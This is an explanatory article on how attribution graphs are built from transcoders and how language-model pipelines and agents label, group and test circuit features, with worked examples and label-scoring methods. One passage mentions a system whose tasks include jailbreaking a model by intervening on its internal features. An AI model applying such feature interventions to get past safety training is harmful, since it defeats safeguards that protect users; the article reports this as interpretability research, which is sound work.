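# Language-model agents that interpret circuits and attribution graphs, and how reliable they are

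## Circuits, attribution graphs and feature labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. One of its aims in language models is to find circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a given behaviour, such as recalling a capital city. Since 2025 researchers have been able to trace a candidate circuit for a single prompt in an attribution graph. This diagram shows the internal parts that contributed to the model's next word, with an estimate of how much each part contributed to the parts after it. An expert needs an hour or more to read one graph, so several groups have used other language models to label the parts, group them, run experiments and write an explanation. Some of these systems are agents, which choose their own experiments and revise their hypotheses over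 several steps.

The target model is the model under study. When another model explains it, the explanation's reliability depends partly on the material it starts from, which already contains several approximations.

### Features and transcoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. At the end, the model converts the list into one score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

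A typical neuron in an MLP layer is active on many unrelated kinds of text, which makes neurons poor building blocks for a circuit. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the target model that is active on some inputs, ideally inputs with something recognisable in common.

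A transcoder, which is a trained substitute for an MLP layer, extracts the features used in attribution graphs. It takes the same input as the layer and computes nearly the same output, but it uses many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky (2024) replaced the layer because an interpretable feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit traced through the original layer tends to become too large to handle.

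In symbols, with h for the numbers that enter the MLP layer, a transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and then the estimated output W_dec z + b_dec.

The function f never returns a negative number. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature on the given token. Training adjusts the W and b terms to reduce the gap between the estimated and the true MLP output, while a penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. Training does not change the target model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that z is often 32 or more times as long as h. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

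*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the current form of attribution graph, uses a cross-layer transcoder instead of a per-layer one. Each of its features reads from one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that the target model amplifies repeatedly across layers therefore shows up as one feature instead of a chain of near-copies. This makes the graphs shorter, but their structure differs from the target model's own.

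### Computing the graph

Transcoders can be used to build a replacement model, which is the target model with its MLP layers swapped for features. The replacement only approximates the original. On a small 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' best version predicted the same next token as the original on about half of their test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they run the target model on it, record the attention patterns (which positions draw on which) and normalisation factors, and fix both at those values in the replacement model. They also add error terms equal to the difference between the transcoders' outputs and the true ones. The resulting local replacement model matches the target model's outputs exactly on that prompt, but it may still react differently when someone changes one of its internal values.

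Freezing makes the total input to any feature, for that one prompt, a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The weight of an edge from node s to node t is the activation of s multiplied by the derivative of t's input with respect to that activation. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

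The same recipe gives a score for a node's contribution to the output. With a for the feature's activation and y for the logit,

score = a × ∂y/∂a.

In a toy model with two features and one output logit, feature A has activation 2, and each unit of A adds 3 to the logit. Feature B has activation 1, and each unit of B adds 2. The logit is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, the score of A is 6 and the score of B is 2. In this case the scores add up to the logit, and setting A to zero would lower the logit by exactly 6.

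Real graphs have long paths as well as direct edges, and far too many of both, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues do not rank nodes by the product above alone. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting table of edges M, they compute

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. This adds up the strength of all paths between any two nodes, a path's strength being the product of its edges. Nodes with the most influence on the output logits stay in the graph until together they account for about 80% of it. In the toy model A has a share of 0.75 and B of 0.25, so A would stay and B would go. Pruning of this kind typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The cut-off is a matter of convenience, as its inventors acknowledge,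 and since the ranking uses absolute values, a feature that pushes the answer down counts as much as one that pushes it up.

### From Dallas to Austin

The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

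Interpreting an attribution graph requires knowing what its features represent. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, record each feature's activation at every token, and collect the passages where the feature is most active, along with some where it is weakly active. They also list the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most. From this material, a person or a language model writes a feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to or promotes. For example, in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model five activating passages and the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens.

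Features near the input are often easy to label because they respond to one word or a few related ones. Features near the output are also often easy, because they can be labelled by the tokens they promote, as in "say Austin". Those in the middle take more work. A label that fits the passages where a feature is active can still be wrong about what the feature computes. Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their labels on two-digit addition, where they could plot each feature's activity over all 10,000 possible problems. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on passages alone. For example, one feature detects when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, but they had taken it for a feature for sums ending in 5 because of the text that tended to follow it. Despite these mistakes, they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones for their graphs.

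Several features in a graph usually play the same role on a given prompt, so the reader merges them into a group called a supernode. The right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, one of the Texas features in Haiku is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal side is irrelevant to the Dallas question, so there the feature belongs with the other Texas features, but on another prompt it might belong elsewhere. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by the vectors the features write and by their connections in the graph, but no method covered the range of groupings they needed. The task required judging meaning in context, which is a large part of why language models later seemed suited to it.

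Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features to produce a readable graph. The "Dallas" supernode feeds "Texas", and the "capital" supernode feeds "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". Dallas features also have direct positive edges to "Austin", so the graph contains a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

### Interventions

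All of this describes the replacement model. To learn whether the target model works the same way, one has to change something inside the target model and see what happens. A number obtained in this way, with no language model interpreting it, is a direct measurement. Researchers use a handful of techniques:

- Ablation sets a component's activation to zero and records the change in the output. Variants insert an average value or one drawn from another input; according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the latter disturbs the model's normal range of activity less.
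- Steering multiplies the activation by some factor, which may be negative.
- Activation patching overwrites the activation with its value from another prompt, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it. Copying a value from a prompt where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

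Researchers use these terms more loosely than this list suggests. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that some authors count ablation, or even something close to steering, as activation patching.

The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing them. It converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token scores, as if the model ended there. In an example from the blog post *Tracing facts through a language model*, the early layers yield generic words, "France" appears briefly around layer 5, and "Paris" dominates from layer 8. This shows that the information is present at a layer, but not that later layers use it.

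For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before steering each group, or supernode, to a negative multiple of its activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

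Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They multiplied the Texas activations by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. This is good evidence that an intermediate "state" representation influences the answer, but the intervention was large. Ameisen and colleagues say that they often have to steer features to negative values because setting them to zero changes the prediction too little, and they suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism.

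### Why a score and an ablation can disagree

An attribution score is an estimate for two reasons. It comes from the replacement model, which may not behave like the target model. It also relies on a gradient, the slope of the output at the current activation, and that slope may change as an ablation moves the activation to zero.

The second problem can occur in the toy model without the first. Feature A keeps its activation of 2 and its weight of 3, and B keeps its weight of 2, but A now suppresses B, so B's activation is 2 − 1.5 × A, or zero if that is negative. With A at 2, the formula gives −1, so B is inactive and the logit is 6. B stays inactive when A changes slightly, so the gradient with respect to A is still 3 and A's score is 6, apparently the whole logit. B's score is zero, and B would not appear in a default graph, which contains only active features.

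Ablating A stops it from suppressing B, so B's activation rises to 2 and adds 4 to the logit. The logit therefore drops only from 6 to 4, a measured effect of 2 compared with A's attribution score of 6. Ameisen and colleagues say that initially inactive components can dampen the effect of an ablation in this way, which is one reason why experiments may not match a graph.

Both numbers are correct. A supplied all 6 points of the logit in the ordinary run, but without A the model would have lost only 2 of them. The explanation "the answer depends on A" is therefore true if it means that A supplied the logit, but mostly false if it means that the model needed A to produce it. An interpreting model that sees only the graph cannot determine how much the two numbers differ.

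The ablation result also depends on which parts of the model the experimenter holds fixed. In the constrained patching that Ameisen and colleagues use, the MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers stay at precomputed values. If B lies in that range, it cannot change, and ablating A lowers the logit by the full 6, exactly as the graph predicts. They point out that if attention is frozen too, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph. The effects further downstream, especially on the output, are the informative part of such an experiment. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of metric and replacement value can lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter. A direct measurement therefore describes the target model only under the particular intervention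 used.

Measurements also take a lot of compute. Ablating every active feature takes one run of the model per feature, while a single backward pass gives the scores of all earlier nodes for a given target. The graph is therefore built first, and interventions are used to test the parts its reader thinks are important.

### The cost of reading by hand

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that a Gemma-2-2B graph for a short factual prompt has 600 to 5,000 features. Their graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182. The human annotation of the same prompt on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and graphs, groups 21 features into five supernodes, so the familiar picture of the circuit includes fewer than one in fifty of the features in their graph. Stricter pruning leaves fewer features to interpret. Patel and colleagues get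 about 585 at one threshold and 40 to 80 at a stricter one.

Birardi and Paulo report that an experienced reader needs about two hours per graph, and Patel and colleagues report one to two hours. Both papers take their figures from earlier work. Patel and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues, who wrote that key mechanisms can emerge in under ten minutes "to a trained eye" and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting validation. Those times come from the team that built the method and its interface, and they apply to prompts where the method works. By the team's rough count, it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a manual pass over the Dallas graph that took several days.

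A graph also covers only one prompt, so a claim about how a model handles a class of questions needs many graphs. Hanna and colleagues described labelling and grouping as highly manual and listed scaling them as an open problem. Patel and colleagues later had a language model annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences. An expert taking one to two hours per graph would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 hours.

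## How a pipeline gets from a graph to a verdict

To get from a pruned attribution graph to an answer, a pipeline has to label the features, group them, test the important ones and draw a conclusion. Existing pipelines differ in how much of this work they give to a language model. In the simplest, the model sorts short descriptions supplied by a program, while in the most autonomous it chooses where in the graph to look, which experiments to run and when to stop. This division of labour affects which mistakes are possible, because a model cannot use evidence it never receives.

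### Sorting labels into groups

Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest procedure that would produce useful annotations. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini does every step on graphs from Gemma-2-2B, starting by labeling the features one at a time. For each feature, it receives the passages that activate it, the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and the prompt that produced the graph, which it may use only to resolve an ambiguity. It returns a label of at most five words and a short elaboration, such as "Dallas (city)" with a note that the feature is active on mentions of Dallas and of local institutions.

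The main decision in labeling a feature is whether it represents a concept or promotes it. If the feature is active on content words, the label names the concept. If it is active on words like "in" or "the" just before the name of a capital, the label is "say capital city". The instructions reserve "say", the stronger claim, for consistent evidence, and they forbid hedging. A feature with five near-identical passages and one with five loosely related passages therefore get labels that look equally certain, and the grouping step uses only these labels.

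Grouping has three phases:

1. The model receives the descriptions of the 50 features with the most influence on the output and sorts them into named supernodes. It may leave features ungrouped.
2. It receives the other features in batches of 50. It assigns each one to an existing supernode, leaves it out or, in rare cases, opens a new supernode.
3. It reviews the whole grouping. It may rename or merge supernodes, move misplaced features and drop supernodes that seem irrelevant to the prompt.

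In every phase, the model also receives the prompt and the target model's three most likely next tokens. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate. One with about 585 features costs about 60 cents, because it takes some 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens.

The grouping model does not receive a feature's layer, token position or edges. After pruning, influence only determines the order in which the model receives the features. Under the instructions, each supernode should feel connected to at least one other, but without the edges the model can judge this only by subject matter. For example, "Texas" and "say Austin" would seem connected even if the graph had no edge between them.

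Access to the prompt can also lead a model to misname features. A model that reads the Dallas prompt can work out "Texas" and might give that name to a group of features that respond to the American South in general. Patel and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring supernode names to come from the feature descriptions instead of the prompt, but the same model both applies this rule and reviews the result.

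The grouping rules also simplify the account of the prompt. They forbid supernodes for punctuation, capitalisation and sentence structure, and the last phase drops concepts not clearly connected to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. If several features respond to "capital" in another sense, such as financial capital, the model merges them into one leftover group called "capital (general)". These rules make sense for a question about state capitals, where such features are mostly irrelevant, but they would work badly in a search for spurious cues, which are often details such as a punctuation mark or a word unrelated to the right answer.

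The pipeline produces an annotated graph, and a person still has to draw the conclusion. To screen their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs, Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each one from 1 to 10 on five scales, including one for hidden intermediate concepts and multi-hop reasoning and one for unexpected mechanisms. They used the scores to select ten graphs for a person to review. The screening model gets the supernodes, a sample of feature descriptions and the target model's prediction, but again no edges. A high score for multi-hop reasoning therefore means that the labels could form a chain of reasoning, and someone would still have to check whether the features actually form one.

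### Assigning roles by rule

Birardi and Paulo use the language model only to write test prompts, and fixed rules then label and group the features. They do this because a feature's activity on a single prompt is ambiguous. For example, a feature that is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt might respond to the word "is", or it might promote whatever comes next.

The pipeline keeps the features that together account for 95% of the influence, usually 200 to 700 of them. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and, where available, in the answer. It then writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original in length and structure but vary the content. One probe for the Dallas prompt is "A state in the United States is Texas". A program runs the target model on every probe and records how strongly each feature responds to each token.

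One feature in layer 20 shows why this helps. On the Dallas prompt its activation is only 3.6, on "is", but on one probe it reaches about 63 on the word "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo conclude that the feature promotes "capital" and name it "Say (capital)". Their reading fits this strongest response well, but it fits less well with another probe, where the feature reaches 26.3 on the "is" before "Austin".

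To automate such readings, the pipeline divides tokens into content words and function words, using a fixed list of 87 English function words. It computes several summary numbers for each feature. One of them is the function-word margin:

margin = 100 × (highest activation on a function word − highest on a content word) / highest activation overall.

For example, a feature that reaches 20 on "is" and at most 8 on any content word has a margin of 100 × (20 − 8)/20 = 60. The pipeline then applies the first of the following rules that fits.

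| Order | Role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector for a single token | The feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes and has no other peak token |
| 2 | "Say X" | The margin is at least 50, confidence that the peaks are on function words is at least 0.90, and the feature is in layer 7 or later |
| 3 | Relationship | The activation is spread across the probe, with a median sparsity below 0.45 |
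| 4 | Concept | The feature is in layer 3 or earlier, or at least half its peaks are on content words, or the margin is below 50 |
| 5 | Review | Nothing above fits, and the pipeline excludes the feature |

Sparsity here is a feature's peak activation minus its mean activation, divided by the peak. It is low for a feature that is about equally active everywhere.

The program names a concept or single-token feature after the content word on which it is most active. For a "Say X" feature, it searches up to seven tokens ahead or back for the word the feature seems to promote. It then groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, leaving out those whose role or name varies too much from probe to probe. In the Dallas graph, this procedure sorts 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes.

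Fixed rules let anyone trace an assignment to the number that caused it, and the same measurements always give the same grouping. The rules still involve judgement. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot circuits and did not test how much the groups change with different thresholds. They describe "Say X" features as belonging to the later half of the network, although the rule allows any layer from 7 onwards in a 26-layer model. "Concept" is close to a default category, since its last condition accepts any feature with a margin below 50 that the earlier rules have not assigned.

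The language model's role is small, but it also limits what the rules can find. The model writes the probes before anyone has seen how the features respond, and it builds them around the concepts it predicts will matter. If the target model relies on something else, such as the length of the prompt, the probes may never vary that factor.

### Clustering features by what they do

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the feature groups from the target model's gradients and uses language models only to describe them. It starts from a set of related prompts instead of a single one. Its features are individual MLP neurons in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method does not depend on that choice.

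Their objection to the usual labelling method is that activating passages show where a neuron is active, but the cause may lie far back in the text and the effect may come much later. When they tested this on Llama, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. They therefore describe each feature by an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers per prompt. With a for the feature's activation, x_i for the vector that represents input token i, and y_j for the logit of candidate next token j, the entries are

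input attribution of token i = x_i · ∂a/∂x_i

output contribution to token j = a × ∂y_j/∂a.

The input attributions show which words the feature's activation came from. The output contributions are the attribution scores described earlier, kept separate for each of the five most likely next tokens.

Two features belong together if both of their lists are similar. For each prompt, let P be the cosine similarity of the two features' input attributions and Q that of their output contributions. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that are proportional to each other, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The method replaces negative values with 0 and takes the harmonic mean:

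similarity on one prompt = 2PQ / (P + Q),

or 0 if P and Q are both 0. If P and Q are both 0.9, the similarity is 0.9. If P is 0.9 and Q is 0.1, it is only 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. If Q is negative, the similarity is 0. This matters because two neurons can respond to the same words and push the answer in opposite directions, and steering them as one group would partly cancel their effects. The overall similarity S of two features is the average over all prompts whose graphs contain both. If no graph contains both, S is 0.

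A standard method called spectral clustering turns the table of similarities into groups. With D for the diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of S, it computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2).

The eigenvectors of L that belong to its k smallest eigenvalues give each feature k coordinates, which place highly similar features close together. The k-means algorithm then groups the features into k clusters. Arora and colleagues choose k by hand, which determines how fine-grained the explanation will be. They use 64 for questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts about medication.

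Only now do language models come in. The pipeline averages the profiles within each cluster and describes them as follows:

1. An explainer model sees the prompts with the most important input words marked and writes several candidate descriptions of what activates the cluster.
2. A simulator model sees one candidate and the unmarked prompts, and predicts a score for every word.
3. The pipeline computes the correlation between the predicted and the true scores, and keeps the candidate with the highest correlation.
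4. Claude Haiku 4.5 plays both parts in a similar procedure for the output, describing which next tokens the cluster raises or lowers.
5. Claude Opus 4.6 condenses the two winning descriptions into a label of a few words.

The simulator tests the longer descriptions but not the short label that a reader sees in the final diagram, and the condensing step can affect how the reader interprets a cluster. In the state-capitals experiment, where "not" marks a cluster that suppresses something, cluster 3 appears as "not[western southern capitals]" in the table of interventions and as "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]" in the list of descriptions. Both labels describe suppressing place names, but they would lead a reader to expect different results from removing the cluster.

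Unlike the grouping model of Patel and colleagues, this method uses information about causes and effects to form the groups. The diagram shows the edge weights between clusters, but the explainer does not receive them. A cluster's description therefore covers what activates it and how it affects the answer, but not which other clusters lie in between.

### Letting the model choose experiments

None of these pipelines lets a language model look at a result and request another measurement. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that can. It starts from a circuit that researchers have already identified instead of an attribution graph. The circuit's components are mostly attention heads, the units of an attention layer, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. In one of the six tasks, the target model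 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit for this task consists of eighteen heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and the agent has to explain what each head does.

The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time. At the start it has 20 example prompts, the token position of interest, and logit lens and attention results for ten of the prompts. It then works in rounds:

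1. It interprets the results of the previous round.
2. It states three to five hypotheses that could explain them. (The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, asks for two to five.)
3. It requests new experiments and gives the purpose of each. A separate program runs them and returns the results.

The agent can use the logit lens and activation patching, and it can look up which positions a head attends to. It can also look up the position of each token, which it needs when it writes its own prompts.

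The agent often wrote its own prompts to test what a head does. To find out whether a head tracks a name's position or a person's identity, it wrote a prompt in which David appears twice and Lisa is the giver. In another prompt, it replaced the two people with a company and its client, to check that the head responds to grammatical roles and not specifically to people. On average, it used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

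The system prompt requires patching, on the grounds that observation alone cannot establish what a component does. Haklay and colleagues also give rules for interpreting the result. If patching lowers the probability of the correct word, the component was helping, and if it raises the probability, the component was interfering. If nothing changes, either the component has no effect or it carries the same information for both prompts. The rules do not mention that another component may have taken over, as feature B partly did in the toy model.

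A run ends when the agent returns a final hypothesis without asking for more experiments, so the agent itself judges whether it has enough evidence. The hypothesis comes with a summary of one to three sentences that must cover most of the prompts and mention important exceptions.

Claude Opus 4.1 then groups the components into clusters, separately for each token position. It uses the written hypotheses and their supporting evidence but runs no more experiments, so this stage is unlikely to reveal that the agent has misdescribed a head. The model must also put every component into a cluster, which may force an unusual head into one where it does not belong. The instructions of Patel and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly allow features to remain ungrouped.

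### One-shot and agentic pipelines

Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a one-shot baseline that used the same language model and the same kinds of evidence. For the baseline, they ran all the tools in advance on ten of the prompts, and for patching they drew ten replacement prompts at random from the task's dataset. The model received all the results at once and had to explain the component in a single pass.

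In an agentic pipeline, each result can change what the model measures next. Making many calls to a language model does not by itself make a pipeline agentic. Patel and colleagues make hundreds of calls for a large graph, but none of them can produce new evidence about a feature. The model that Birardi and Paulo use designs experiments, but only before it has seen any results. Arora and colleagues generate up to 20 candidate descriptions and use the simulator to choose one, but the explainer does not use the simulator's score to write a better description.

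The ability to write new prompts is useful when several hypotheses fit the available data. Suppose a head attends to "Mary" in every example, and the recipient's name always comes first in the sentence. The head might be attending to the first name, or to the name of the person who is not giving the drink. A one-shot model can separate these hypotheses only if the bundle happens to include a prompt with the names in the other order, whereas an agent can write that prompt itself. This doesn't necessarily make the agent's final explanations better. Haklay and colleagues found that the two systems agreed with published explanations about equally well.

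An agent that chooses its own experiments can also make new mistakes. It can run only those likely to support its current hypothesis, or stop after the first result that fits. Its evidence differs from one run to the next. Haklay and colleagues repeated each component analysis three times and the clustering five times per analysis, and averaged the results. A fixed pipeline collects the same evidence every time, so repeating it would not reveal a gap in that evidence. If it discards punctuation, for instance, it does so on all 1,000 graphs.

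### Asking the graph a question

All the systems above produce descriptions, which a person has to turn into an answer to a practical question. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) also automates this step. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether spurious features drive a prediction, and several language-model agents search for the answer by following paths of more than one hop through the attribution graph.

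The system uses existing language models without further training. To adapt it to a kind of task, a user writes a "skill", a prompt that comes with suitable tools, such as one for steering transcoder features. Tan and colleagues use three tasks. The first is to find spurious features in the circuits of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. The second is to extract hidden knowledge from models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the player must not say a certain word. The third is to jailbreak a model, or get past its safety training, by intervening on its features.

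The paper's abstract gives only this outline and does not specify how many agents there are, how they divide the work, which edges and labels each one sees, or what ends a search. These details determine how the system can fail. Two oracles that both "traverse the graph" could differ greatly if one opened every strong node and the other followed only the strongest path.

### A constructed traversal

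This example is invented and does not reproduce the design of any of these systems. A target model classifies messages to a landlord as "urgent" or "routine". It labels the message "The heating has failed and it is freezing !!" as "urgent". Someone asks an oracle whether this prediction relies on a spurious cue.

The graph has three features between the input and the output. All the edges are positive, and their weights are shares, so the weights of the edges into each node add up to 1.

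| Node | Inputs to the node, with edge weights |
|---|---|
| Output "urgent" | "equipment failure" 0.40, "tenant distress" 0.35, "end of message" 0.25 |
| Feature "equipment failure" | the word "failed" 0.70, the word "heating" 0.30 |
| Feature "tenant distress" | the token "!!" 0.80, the word "freezing" 0.20 |
| Feature "end of message" | the token "!!" 1.00 |

A careful oracle might proceed like this:

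1. It opens the output node and reads three labels. Equipment failure and distress look like good reasons to call a message urgent. The relevance of "end of message" is unclear.
2. It opens "equipment failure" and finds "failed" and "heating". This accounts for 0.40 of the influence, all of it from a sensible source.
3. It opens "tenant distress" and finds that most of the input comes from the exclamation marks. The path from "!!" through this feature has a strength of 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28.
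4. It opens "end of message", where the path from "!!" has a strength of 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25.
5. It adds the two paths. Exclamation marks supply 0.53 of the traced influence, and the three content words supply the other 0.47.
6. It deletes the exclamation marks and runs the target model again. The probability of "urgent" falls from 0.95 to 0.70.

The verdict is that the prediction relies partly on a spurious cue, exclamation marks, which account for about half of the traced influence. Without them, the model is less confident but gives the same answer.

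There are at least five points at which this could have gone wrong:

- A label can be wrong. "Tenant distress" mainly detects repeated exclamation marks, but its activating passages were probably angry messages, so a model that read five of them could easily have chosen this label. An oracle that trusts the label and skips step 3 finds only the 0.25 that comes through "end of message".
- The oracle may fail to follow a path. If it skips "end of message" because punctuation looks like clutter, it finds only 0.28. If it also trusts the wrong label, it finds no spurious influence at all.
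- It may ignore the weights. It then sees three sensible words and one pair of exclamation marks, and concludes that the prediction is mostly about content. The three words together have less influence than the exclamation marks.
- It may stop early. After step 2 it has a coherent story, in which the heating failed and the model therefore called the message urgent. The story is true as far as it goes, but it covers only 0.40 of the influence, and an oracle that stops here will answer "no".
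- The summary may be overconfident. An oracle could complete all six steps and then report that punctuation drives the prediction. That leaves out the 0.47 from the content words and the result of the experiment. It also invites the reader to generalise from one message to the whole classifier.

These errors can compound. A reassuring label makes the oracle less likely to open a node, and a plausible partial story makes it more likely to stop investigating. The question's wording also leaves unclear how much influence counts as "relies on". One oracle might require half of the traced influence, while another might require a change in the target model's answer. On this message, they would reach opposite verdicts from the same measurements.

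If the oracle logs the nodes it opened and the weights it saw, a reader can later spot a skipped path, an ignored weight or an early stop, and can check the summary against the numbers. The reader can't detect the wrong label from the log, because the log just repeats "tenant distress". To find that mistake, someone has to reread the activating passages with other explanations in mind, or add exclamation marks to a cheerful message and see whether the feature activates.

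## Labels scored by other language models

The easiest way to test a feature label is to give it to a second language model and measure how well that model predicts where the feature is active. This doesn't require changing anything inside the target model, so a research group can score thousands of labels this way. Arora et al. and Patel et al. both use tests of this kind to argue that their labels are about as good as a person's.

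### Simulation and detection

Simulation scoring goes back to work that Bills and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2023. A simulator model predicts a feature's activation on each token from the label and the text, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. With x for the true values, y for the predicted ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

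The correlation is 1 if the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "Texas", and the text is "She moved from Texas to Ohio".

| | She | moved | from | Texas | to | Ohio | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from the label "Texas" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
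| Predicted from the label "US states" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.63 |

The label "Texas" gets a perfect score of 1 even though the simulator predicted 8 instead of 10, because correlation does not depend on scale. The label "US states" is too broad, so the simulator wrongly predicts activation on "Ohio", which lowers the score. With the text "She moved from Texas to study", both labels would have scored 1. The test can distinguish two labels only if the texts include a case where the labels lead to different predictions.

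Detection scoring needs one yes-or-no answer per text instead of a number per token, so it takes less compute. A language-model judge receives the label and a shuffled set of texts, and picks the texts it predicts will activate the feature. Precision is the share of its picks that are right. Recall is the share of the activating texts that it picks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right.

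Suppose that five of ten texts activate the feature. All five are about Texas, and two of them mention Dallas. Of the five that don't activate it, four mention other states and one is a recipe.

| Label | Texts the judge picks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 5 active | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "US states" | 5 active, 4 silent | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
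| "Dallas" | 2 active | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

The broad label matches every active text, but nearly half of its matches are wrong. It scores higher than the narrow label "Dallas" on F1 but lower on accuracy. Many studies use accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it as the formula for the automatic score in SAEBench, a benchmark for methods that extract features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies it to single neurons, with ten active and ten silent texts for each, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy averages 0.565 for neurons in an ordinary small model and 0.866 for neurons in a model that allows only a few of them to be active at once.

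The broad label scored badly in the example only because four silent texts mentioned states. If the experimenter draws silent texts at random from a large body of text, few of them will mention a state, and "US states" will score almost as well as "Texas". The score also depends on the choice of active texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), labels scored markedly lower on random fragments of text than on a mixture that included the fragments with the strongest activations.

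### Model labels against human ones

Arora and colleagues used simulation scoring to compare their pipeline with an expert at describing eight supernodes for the Dallas prompt. Researchers had built these supernodes by hand from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The expert and the explainer model worked from the same examples. The simulator then used each description to predict how much each input word contributes to the supernode and how much the supernode contributes to each candidate next token.

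| Supernode | Inputs, expert | Inputs, model | Outputs, expert | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

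The expert and the model had nearly the same average score on inputs (0.779 and 0.774), but the expert did better on all three "say" supernodes. On outputs, the model scored higher on seven of the eight supernodes and tied on the other, averaging 0.812 to the expert's 0.648.

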